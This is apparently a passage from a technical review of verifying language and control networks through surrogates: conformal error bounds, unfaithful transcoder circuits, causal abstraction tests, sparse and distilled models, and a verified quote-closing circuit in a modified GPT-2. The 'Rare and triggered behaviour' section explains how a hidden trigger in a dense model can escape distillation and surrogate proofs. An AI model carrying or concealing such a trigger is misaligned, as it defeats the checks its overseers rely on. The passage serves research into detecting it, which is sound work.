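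For these three networks, the method runs each image with 8,000 random perturbations and takes the second-largest error as the bound. With 99.7% confidence over the random draw of the calibration sample, at least 99.9% of random perturbations keep every score within its computed range. If a pixel's label cannot change within these ranges, the method marks the pixel as robust.

The plain version of the method centres a box on the average output and scales it with the rank rule. This box can be much too large when there are millions of outputs. A surrogate can account for some of the variation, so the statistical bound only has to cover the rest. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* introduced a version with a trained surrogate network, but that version could not handle as many perturbed pixels as the newer experiments use.

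The newer surrogate runs the original network, compresses the scores, and moves the result to the nearest point in the convex hull of outputs recorded on 4,000 other perturbations. Its output always lies in this hull, so its reachable set is known without analyzing the network's layers. The rank rule bounds how far the original output can lie from the surrogate's. The surrogate is no easier to interpret than the dense model, because it contains the whole dense model.

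It is also unclear how much the surrogate improves on the plain box. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues plot both reachable sets for a toy network with two outputs, where the surrogate's set fits the outputs more closely, but they give no figure for the improvement. On the largest network, the two methods did about equally well, so they used the plain box, which is faster. For one street scene, they compared the surrogate-based ranges with the outputs from a million random perturbations. The observed outputs spanned about 53% of the computed ranges, which is fairly tight for a network of this size.

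### Random inputs and chosen inputs

These guarantees hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so they are much weaker than they may sound. On the largest segmentation network, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues compared their plain conformal prediction method with randomized smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. For perturbations with a total length of up to 0.82, conformal prediction left 0.08% of pixels undecided, while the better of two smoothing methods left 28%.

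However, the smoothing guarantee covers every perturbation within that distance, while the conformal one covers perturbations drawn uniformly at random. The images have about 6.3 million colour values, and with that many dimensions a random perturbation typically moves only about 1/2,500 of its length in any particular direction. An attacker who knows the most damaging direction can move the full length in it. The conformal result is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks, and much of its advantage probably arises because random perturbations are easier to guarantee against.

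Even without an attacker, the failure rate is an average over all inputs of the kind used for calibration. In the pendulum test, one set of 60 runs covers a square of starting states that contains 625 of the small cells. The method produces a separate verdict for each cell, but with a 5% failure rate over the square, the bound could fail from every starting state in 31 of them.

A developer can calibrate separately on a group that matters if they can identify it and collect enough examples. For α = 0.05, 19 independent prompts in a rare language would be enough for a bound on that language, but that bound would be the largest error among the 19.

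### Allowing for a shift

Robust conformal prediction allows new inputs to come from a different distribution than the calibration data, as long as the distribution of errors shifts by no more than a stated amount. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh measure this shift, s, by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. They need to bound only the shift in the errors, which cannot exceed the shift in the trajectories.

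If an error is below some level with probability p during calibration, its probability of being below that level after the shift is at least p − s. The remedy is to use a higher rank. Their later paper, *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025), gives it as

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 + 1/k)(1 − α + s)⌉.

A 95% guarantee under a shift of 0.04 thus requires roughly the 99th percentile of the calibration errors and at least 199 samples, compared with 19 without a shift. *PCA-DDReach* provides such a guarantee for a simulated vehicle powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps, using 10,000 calibration trajectories. It also reduces inflation by aligning the error box with the directions in which the errors vary most.

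The 2024 experiments allowed for much larger shifts. The researchers calibrated on one simulated system and tested on another with more noise. For the quadcopter, they multiplied the noise covariance by 1.8 and then by 2.2. The last two columns give the share of errors on the noisier system that stayed within each bound.

| System | Shift allowed | Coverage guaranteed | Coverage of ordinary bound | Coverage of robust bound |
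|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

In every case, the ordinary bound fell short of the guaranteed coverage and the robust bound exceeded it. But the guarantees are modest, and they could not be much better with shifts this large. No finite bound exists unless α is greater than s, because otherwise the shift alone could account for every permitted failure. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million would therefore require a shift smaller than that, and realistic changes in how people use a model are unlikely to be so small.

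The method also requires knowing s, the size of the shift. In these experiments, the researchers created the shift and checked its size with 300,000 trajectories. A developer could estimate s from deployment data, but with enough data to do that, they could usually calibrate on it directly. The method does not cover attackers. If they can reliably find inputs whose errors exceed a 95% bound, the probability of exceeding it rises from about 5% to nearly 100%, a shift of about 0.95.

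### What a bridged language model would need

These studies concern controllers, physical simulations and image networks, so any conclusion about a bridged language model is an inference from them. For the task of closing a string with the correct quotation mark, for example, a verifier would first have to prove that the sparse model scores the correct mark above the wrong one by at least some margin m on every prompt in a stated domain.

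The developer would then collect independent prompts from that domain, in the proportions expected in deployment. The prompts could not come from the data used to train the sparse model or its bridges, since the errors there would probably be unusually small. For each prompt, the developer would record the shortfall, which is the sparse model's lead minus the dense model's. With 999 prompts and α = 0.001, the bound is the largest shortfall. If m is 1.2 and the largest shortfall is 0.8, the dense model should choose the right mark on a new prompt with probability at least 99.9%.

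For longer answers, the developer could let the dense model write each response, run the sparse model on the same text, and record the largest shortfall at any token. This resembles Geng and colleagues' action-based gap. Their trajectory-based gap would require comparing whole answers that the two models wrote separately, which is harder because the answers can diverge after a single different word. Tokens in the same response are not independent, so each response would count as one sample, and a thousand responses of 500 tokens would give 1,000 samples rather than 500,000.

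The developer could have reached the same 99.9% figure for the quotation marks by testing the dense model alone. If the sparse model leads by at least 1.2 on every prompt and no shortfall exceeds 0.8, the dense model must have led by at least 0.4 on all 999 prompts, so it answered every one correctly. By the same rank argument, 999 correct answers in a row support that figure without a sparse model, bridge or verifier. For any single property, whenever the surrogate route succeeds, a direct test on the same prompts succeeds too.

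The surrogate is more useful when a developer wants to establish many properties. Suppose they calibrate a bound ε on the largest difference in any token's score. They can then verify new properties of the sparse model later, and every property that holds with a margin of more than 2ε carries over with the same overall failure rate. Choosing properties after looking at the dense model's test results is less safe, because some might hold on those prompts by chance. The pendulum test similarly reuses each set of 60 runs for hundreds of cells, which probably helps explain why the trajectory-based method verified more than conformal prediction alone.

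These output comparisons don't use the bridges, which help only by making the two models more alike. A developer could also calibrate the bridges by recording the largest conversion error at any layer for each prompt, scaled as in the quadcopter experiment, and applying the rank rule to these errors. The result would bound how much the sparse model's converted activations differ from the dense model's on most prompts like those sampled, which comparing outputs alone cannot do.

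## When a surrogate gives the same outputs by a different computation

Testing a surrogate and a dense model on sampled inputs can show that they usually agree on similar inputs, but their agreement on other kinds of inputs depends on how each model computes its outputs.

If there were a proven bound on how far a surrogate's outputs can differ from the dense model's, a guarantee about outputs would not depend on how the surrogate computes them. Nobody has such a bound for a large language model, so people who study a surrogate have to hope that it works the way the dense model does and will therefore keep agreeing with it on untested inputs.

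### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In an early test of this, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained models seem to find it by computing the nesting depth at every position in the first layer, then attending in the second layer to the latest bracket at the current depth.

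Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and left the rest of the model alone:

- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the queries and keys, measured on 1,000 training sequences.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical values from the same sequences.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the best-matching key, and needs no data.

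The simplified model, with queries and keys cut to four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sentences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate. Both did worse on sentences nested deeper than 10. The original got about 75% of those right, and a simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original performed adequately.

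The strongest directions seem to record only coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These are enough for most familiar sentences. The original model also uses finer information about depth, but the simplification discards the weaker directions that contain it.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction, matching the original on everything except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This error is more dangerous when transferring a guarantee, because a surrogate that generalises better than the dense model can have a property that the dense model lacks.

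The same gap appeared in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on the unseen languages, especially for closing brackets and repeated names. In the worst case, reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 gave 75% agreement for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages on repeated names that the original predicted correctly. That head appears to copy earlier text, which requires precise matching. More deeply nested Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

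These models were small, and each simplification changed only one component. Later researchers found similar failures in transcoders and pruned circuits, and they have a better idea of the causes.

### How training can favour a shortcut

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can fit a function using the wrong mechanism. It is an informal note from Anthropic that Olah asks readers to treat as preliminary. The function returns the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number compute it exactly, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and a transcoder trained on random lists learns this solution.

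Olah then made one list, three 1s followed by zeros, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises this list and outputs it whole. Training penalises active features, and one feature for the whole list incurs a smaller penalty than three separate ones. The transcoder had therefore memorised a list that the original model handles like any other.

Suppose the memorised feature is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and the transcoder adds it to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list, the feature equals 1, which is correct. If x₁ is lowered to 0.9 and no other feature is active, all three outputs drop to 0.9, although only the first should.

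The outputs at the repeated list are right, but the slopes are wrong. Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the slopes too. The table of slopes, which gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output, is the Jacobian, J. Comparing whole tables is expensive, so the extra penalty uses random directions v:

average over v of ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖².

On average, this is proportional to the squared difference between the full tables. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah notes that a transcoder might lower the penalty artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which have steep slopes but are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable, because superposition probably adds clutter to the dense model's slopes. The penalty applies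 only at training inputs, so it can't rule out a different mechanism on other inputs.

The sparsity penalty also encourages shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests one on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. After training on all 16 possible inputs, the transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas a new second-layer feature adds more.

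The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that write only to their own layer had similar numbers of active features across layers.

In the comments on the forum version, one commenter argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reply was that two circuits can agree on every input and still differ. Which view is right depends on the property being guaranteed. In the XOR example, any guarantee about outputs on the 16 inputs carries over exactly. But the network first computes two XORs and then combines them, which the transcoder does not do.

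### What changes when a dense model becomes sparse

Retraining a dense model to be sparse might preserve its mechanism, since training starts from the dense weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention by adding an on-off gate to every attention edge, meaning every pair of positions between which a head could move information. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the prediction loss. If the loss rises above the limit, the pressure towards sparsity eases automatically.

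| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and the sparse OLMo scored close to the original on standard benchmarks. The sparse models also had much smaller circuits. On a copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 61 attention heads to account for 90% of the dense GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only 9 for the sparse version.

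The sparse circuits relied partly on different heads, so they were not just trimmed versions of the dense ones. On two GPT-2 tasks, Draye and colleagues ranked the heads in each model by how much they affected the answer, and the top heads overlapped by about 40 to 50%. Two random sets of 10 heads from GPT-2's 144 would overlap by about 7%. For individual attention edges on ordinary text, the overlap was only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads. The sparse model also largely lost the dense model's pattern of directing much of the attention in later layers to the start-of-text marker.

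Draye and colleagues reply that they never aimed to preserve the dense circuit. They think dense models spread simple tasks over needlessly many parts, and they want training to reorganise the computation into something simpler. This is a good answer if people will use the sparse model, but it does not help someone who wants to explain the dense one, because an explanation of the reorganised circuit may not apply to the original.

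Overlap is an imperfect measure of whether two models compute the same way, because they could use the same heads for different purposes or different heads for the same purpose. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns against judging a circuit by how many components it shares with a known one, and recommends checking whether the model still behaves the same when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The low overlap removes the main reason to assume that the sparse and dense GPT-2 use the same algorithm, but it does not prove that they use different ones.

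### Deleting connections that seem useless

A more cautious approach leaves the trained weights alone and deletes only the connections that do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They expressed the model in terms of tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores, then calculated "virtual weights", which describe how these units directly affect one another. The roughly 331 million virtual weights all come from the 2.9 million parameters and pass through a residual stream of 256 channels, so they can't all vary independently.

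Some virtual weights are accidents of this compression. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model normally outweigh this connection. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

Deleting the 70% of weights estimated to change the output probabilities least on average raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. Deleting 70% still leaves about 99 million weights, so the result is far from a simple description of the model.

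The pruned model is also not quite the same as the dense model. A weight can score low because it never matters, or because it matters only in contexts that are rare in the training text. If an unusual prompt weakened the parts of the dense model that normally outweigh the connection promoting "utions", the dense model might produce "utions", while a pruned model without that connection would not. Turner and colleagues did not test for this, but an attacker looking for strange behaviour would have good reason to try such prompts. Deleting harmful weights could also make the surrogate perform better than the dense model, as one-hot attention did on deeply nested brackets.

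We cannot fix the mismatch by deleting the same connections from the dense model. Turner and colleagues point out that a virtual weight is a product of several of the transformer's matrices, so removing a virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters.

### Testing for a shared mechanism

Outputs alone cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always agree, so researchers intervene on the models' internal values. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes causal abstraction, the formal framework for these interventions, as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. The framework's basic test is the interchange intervention, in which we run a model on one input (the base), replace one internal value with the value it takes on another input (the source), and let the model finish its computation.

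Suppose networks P and Q both add three numbers, a, b and c. P computes a + b first, and Q computes b + c first. On the base input (1, 2, 3), both output 6. We then rerun each network on the base input, but replace its intermediate sum with the one it computes on a source input, (4, 0, 7). In P, the intermediate sum changes from 3 to 4, so the output is 4 + 3 = 7. In Q, it changes from 5 to 7, so the output is 1 + 7 = 8. The algorithm "add a and b, then add c" predicts 7, which matches P but not Q, even though the two networks give the same output on every input when nothing is replaced.

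An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that every such swap has the same effect on both. In practice, researchers try a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A sparse surrogate could take the algorithm's place, in which case one would swap a channel in the sparse model and its counterpart in the dense model, then compare the results. This would be a stricter test than most of the stitching experiments described earlier, which check only whether converted activations lead to the right output.

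Exact matches are rare, so each step in the chain described earlier, from circuit to sparse model to dense model, has some error. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) show that the total error depends heavily on how we measure the error at each step.

One example starts with a causal model of a room whose temperature depends on two air conditioners. The first simplification ignores one air conditioner, and the second ignores the other as well. With both units set to 100, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after simplifying is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second. The divergence between the original model and the final one is 1.52, which is more than the sum of the two steps, 0.61. In other examples, the total divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence at each step is arbitrarily small.

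Rischel and Weichwald define a different error measure, for which the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors at each step. On the same example, it gives 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 overall. Worst-case differences in scores, the ε of earlier sections, also have this property. KL divergences do not, so small divergences at each step would not bound the difference between a circuit and the dense model it is supposed to explain.

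### Maps that can align anything

A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers usually train an alignment map before making swaps. This is a reversible function that transforms a layer's activations so that the variable occupies a few coordinates. They swap those coordinates, then apply the map in reverse to recover ordinary activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test loses its meaning if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly weak conditions. The set of inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some setting that produces it. The network also needs enough neurons to hold the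 algorithm's variables in the right order.

A flexible map can compute a variable in the algorithm that the network has not yet computed. Suppose the algorithm first checks whether two shapes match, while the network carries both shapes forward and compares them only in its last layer. A map applied before the last layer can compare the shapes itself and put the result in one coordinate. When we swap that coordinate, the inverse map can produce activations that make the last layer give the required answer. The network then passes the test even though it had not compared the shapes at the layer where we applied the map.

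This also happens in experiments. In one task, a model had to name the recipient to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Language models with random weights could not do this task at all, but with flexible maps they matched a simple algorithm for it on 100% of the swaps.

The general result no longer applies if the map must be linear, because a linear map cannot carry out arbitrary computations itself. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps achieved a nearly perfect match only once training was complete, and they improved roughly as the model got better at the task. They were sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may have learned a little of the task themselves.

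The restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, which seems reasonable for now. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers had found this in small recurrent networks. Another safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. A flexible map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set.

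Even linear maps can mislead us about what controls a model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. In the paper's thought experiment, an added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the verb.

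We can write the activations as two numbers. The first is the idle gender neuron, which is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". A sentence about a man is at (−3, −1) and one about a woman is at (3, −1), so both get "is". Suppose we take the man's sentence as the base and replace only its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the woman's. This adds 3, half of the gender difference of 6, to each coordinate. The base moves to (0, 2) and the verb becomes "are". The swap makes a difference in gender change the verb from singular to plural, although the model has no connection between the two.

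Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such parasite features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. High interchange accuracy is therefore necessary for a shared mechanism but not sufficient. The bridge experiments of Gao and colleagues have a related weakness, because steering the dense model along a decoder direction shows that the direction can change the output, but not that the dense model normally uses it to carry the information in the sparse channel.

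Pruning can also produce mechanisms that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori applied pruning to the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, so the nonsense circuit's larger size was some evidence that it was spurious.

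Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether two models share an algorithm without first working out what it is. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if the variants are closer only half the time, and 0 if they are always closer.

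Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of different algorithms that both sorted the list scored 0.43 on average, while pairs in which one sorted and the other counted scored 0.01. On the task of naming a recipient, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. They conclude that, for this task, one could study Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B.

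This is close to what a surrogate needs, and the two Pythia models were not trained to match. But the method requires already having a circuit for each model, and the language-model scores come from 200 sentences of one kind. The method could support the claim that two models share a mechanism on ordinary examples of a task, but not on every input in a domain.

### Rare and triggered behaviour

A distilled student can be as accurate as its teacher and still disagree with it on many inputs. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on up to 20%. The disagreements may also cluster in particular kinds of input. Friedman and colleagues compare their results with a 2019 study by Hooker and colleagues, in which pruning vision models mainly hurt performance on a subset of images that people also tend to find difficult.

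Behaviour that needs a trigger is even harder to transfer. Suppose a teacher acts normally unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. A set of 100,000 ordinary prompts has about a 90% chance of not containing the phrase. If the phrase is absent and the teacher's other outputs are unaffected, the student gets the same training data as it would from a teacher with no trigger, so it can't learn the triggered behaviour from that data.

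A much larger dataset would include the phrase, but learning the response would barely lower the student's average divergence. Even a divergence of 5 on every triggered prompt would add only 0.000005 to the average. A small or very sparse student has limited capacity, and using it on common text would probably lower the average more.

Matching activations as well as outputs, as bridges do, might not help, because the parts of the dense model that respond to the trigger could stay inactive on ordinary text. A surrogate built from the dense model's own weights starts out with those parts, but pruning based on ordinary text might remove them because they seem to have no effect.

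A developer who suspects a particular trigger can add examples of it to the distillation data or try it on the dense model. If nobody suspects it, a verifier might prove that the surrogate doesn't behave badly on any input, including those with the trigger. The proof would be correct, but the dense model could still behave badly when the trigger is present.

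## Deploying the checked model instead of the dense one

A hidden trigger in a dense model matters only if someone runs the dense model. If developers deploy the surrogate instead, they don't need an error bound, a bridge or a shared mechanism, because the proof already applies to the network in use. But the surrogate has to perform well enough for the job.

### Trees and smaller networks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains decision trees to imitate neural networks that play games or control machines. A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of simple tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of some point. The paper's method, VIPER, runs the current tree, records the action the network would choose in each state the tree reaches, and fits a new tree to all the data collected. It weights each state by the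 gap between the future rewards the network predicts for its best and worst actions, so states where a bad action would lose more reward count for more. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a perfect player with 769 nodes, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

A path through a tree is a list of inequalities, so a solver can check every path. Bastani and colleagues did this for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces without friction. Their 31-node tree never lost in testing, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. They added a rule at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region, ran the solver again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network handled that starting position correctly, but they note that they cannot tell whether it fails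 from other positions.

In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) kept the model a neural network but simplified it. Their tool, R4V, removes or shrinks layers and then distils the original network into the new architecture. They tested it on DAVE-2, a network with 82,669 neurons that steers a car from camera images. The verifier Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours on each of ten properties of the original and returned "unknown" every time. After R4V removed two layers containing only 1.5% of the neurons, Neurify proved all ten properties of the distilled network in under three hours each.

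| Model checked | Guarantee | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired tree for simplified Pong | Never loses | The ball must start in the upper half of the screen and keep a minimum vertical speed |
| 3-node tree balancing a pole on a cart | The pole stays up | Ten time steps, with approximate physics |
| 769-node tree for Atari Pong | Chooses the same action in all nearby states | Five starting states |
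| DAVE-2 student with 81,405 neurons | Steers within 10 degrees of the correct angle despite small pixel changes | Ten images |

None of these guarantees covers the network that the tree or student imitates. A tree or student can also meet them and still perform badly. One DAVE-2 student with only 11 neurons passed all ten checks within seconds, although Shriver and colleagues considered its steering too inaccurate to use. A network that barely reacts to its input is easy to prove robust, and it may stay within 10 degrees of the correct steering angle on many images because most driving is nearly straight.

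Trees also become large on harder problems. VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot. That tree earned about 4% less reward than the network, and Bastani and colleagues did not verify it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow the computations of such deep trees. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the trees are also not always as small as they could be.

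A student can be easier to verify without being smaller than its teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the same architecture for both. The teacher is already robust to attacks, but its bounds are too loose for a verifier to prove much. The student learns to give the teacher's answers even on attacked images. A second loss term carries ranges through the student's layers, as in the earlier two-neuron example, and penalises the worst outcome those ranges allow. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy so far on several image benchmarks. They certify only the student and use the teacher only to train it.

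### Three ways to verify a transformer circuit

This approach is harder to apply to language models, and the most detailed attempt covers a single task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) distinguishes three settings by what the proof is about.

Direct verification encodes a circuit exactly as the model computes it. Somani did this for a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that chooses closing quotation marks and brackets. Each task has 128 possible inputs.

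Surrogate-mediated verification leaves the circuit alone and checks a description of it. Let C be the circuit, S a small ReLU network trained to imitate it, and P a short readable program. Write d(C, x) for the answer that C prefers among the task's candidates, such as the two kinds of quotation mark. On a finite set of inputs D, this route needs two equalities:

d(S, x) = d(C, x) for every x in D

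P(x) = d(S, x) for every x in D.

Together, the two equalities imply that the program gives the circuit's answer everywhere in D. No ε is needed because they compare the chosen answers instead of the scores. But both must hold on the same D. If the first equality is checked only on a sample, the program could match the surrogate perfectly and still differ from the circuit outside that sample. Extending the result to the whole model M requires a third equality, d(C, x) = d(M, x).

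Somani tried this on two circuits derived from Gao and colleagues' sparse models. For bracket counting, the solver proved that the program matched the surrogate. For quotation marks, the program had matched every example used to fit it, but the solver found an input on which it differed from the surrogate: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The program closes the string with a double quote, while the circuit and the surrogate close it with a single quote. The program's answer looks correct, so the program seems to describe what the circuit should do instead of what it does.

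A third route, verified distillation, replaces part of the model with a program and then verifies the result. Somani used it for a model the size of GPT-2 Small.

### A verified circuit in a modified GPT-2

Ordinary attention is hard to encode because it multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input. Somani therefore changed the architecture before looking for a circuit. The modified model uses a piecewise-linear attention function, a similar activation function in its MLPs, and no normalisation. These changes raised the loss on web text from 3.134 to 3.206.

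Somani then replaced the query-key part of two attention heads with programs that set where each head attends based on token identities and positions. After further training, the final circuit needed only one of these heads. Its three edges run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the program head, and from the head to the output scores. Gao and colleagues' quote-closing circuit has a similar overall structure.

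The domain is a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark. Once the prompt is fixed, so are the program's choices and the sign of every neuron's input, and the whole circuit reduces to exact arithmetic on fractions. In about 67 seconds, Somani's verifier established four properties:

- The circuit chooses the correct quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts.
- Changing the irrelevant content of a prompt never changes the choice.
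- Cutting any of the three edges causes errors on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every channel of the final residual stream moves by up to 0.01.

The last property uses another form of the margin argument. Each candidate's score is a weighted sum of the residual channels. If each channel moves by at most ε, the lead of one candidate over another changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. With a lead of 0.3 and a sum of 20, for example, the choice stays the same as long as every channel moves by less than 0.015. The smallest such limit among the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

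This proof covers continuous changes, which testing could not exhaust, but the first property only requires checking a list. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit would establish that property, and reports a counterexample outside the list. The proof also compares only two tokens, so it would not rule out the model preferring an unrelated word. It applies to a circuit in a modified model, whereas Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in unmodified image networks. The final model's loss is about 3.24, roughly 0.11 higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2 trained the same way.

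### Where the approach failed

Somani first tried to find exact circuits in the modified model without installing any programs. For brackets, a circuit that was perfect on 256 prompts got 247 of 256 new ones right. Selecting a circuit on 512 prompts improved this to 255 of 256. A bracket circuit selected on 768 prompts got all 512 new ones right, but it had 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads. The corresponding quote circuit had only 17 edges and made one mistake.

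Both tasks require the model to find an opening symbol and choose the matching closing symbol, so the bracket task isn't inherently more complicated. The difference seems to come from how this model spreads the two behaviours over its parts. A simple task doesn't guarantee a small exact circuit, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to extract verifiable circuits.

Replacing an attention head with a program also makes some retraining necessary, because the new head doesn't fit the rest of the network perfectly. When Somani retrained the whole small model, it performed the task well but stopped depending on the program. Penalising the model for this moved the mechanism into a different attention head. At GPT-2 scale, two attempts failed to restore perfect answers. A third succeeded, but removing both program heads then left every answer unchanged, so a proof about the programs would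 have been irrelevant to the full model's answers.

Somani solved this by freezing every parameter outside the program heads and training only the weights that carry information through those heads. Suppose the network's output is g·p + r, where p comes from the program, r comes from everything else, and only g can change. Removing the program sets p to zero and leaves r, whatever the value of g. Likewise, training the heads' own weights cannot change how the network behaves without the heads, so it cannot create a new bypass.

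The restricted training doesn't remove an unverified route that already existed, though. With both heads switched off, the model answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly before any programs were installed, and the same number after the restricted training. The full model therefore needs the program heads on only 24 prompts, and on the others the unverified route can produce the answer by itself. The full model chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts, but Somani showed this by running it and proved nothing about the other route.

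### Turning learned behaviour into code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose replacing the whole network with ordinary code that comes with a proof of its safety. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms during training, and AI tools would then convert those algorithms into the code. People would write the specification with help from AI. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof, because a simple program can check the proof, and one such checker has only about 300 lines.

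They expect little loss of performance. They argue that neural networks are good at learning because gradient descent can improve all the weights gradually, but that once training has found an algorithm, the network is only one of many ways to run it.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 62 small tasks involving lists of numbers. For each task, they trained a recurrent network, which reads a list one element at a time and carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Their program, MIPS, simplifies the trained network and groups its hidden states into clusters. It then interprets the clusters as bits or whole numbers and searches for short formulas that describe how these values change.

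In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS found the formulas taught in school. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the previous carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. Michaud and colleagues translated the resulting Python code into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and added annotations by hand. Dafny proved that the program correctly adds all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-bit numbers.

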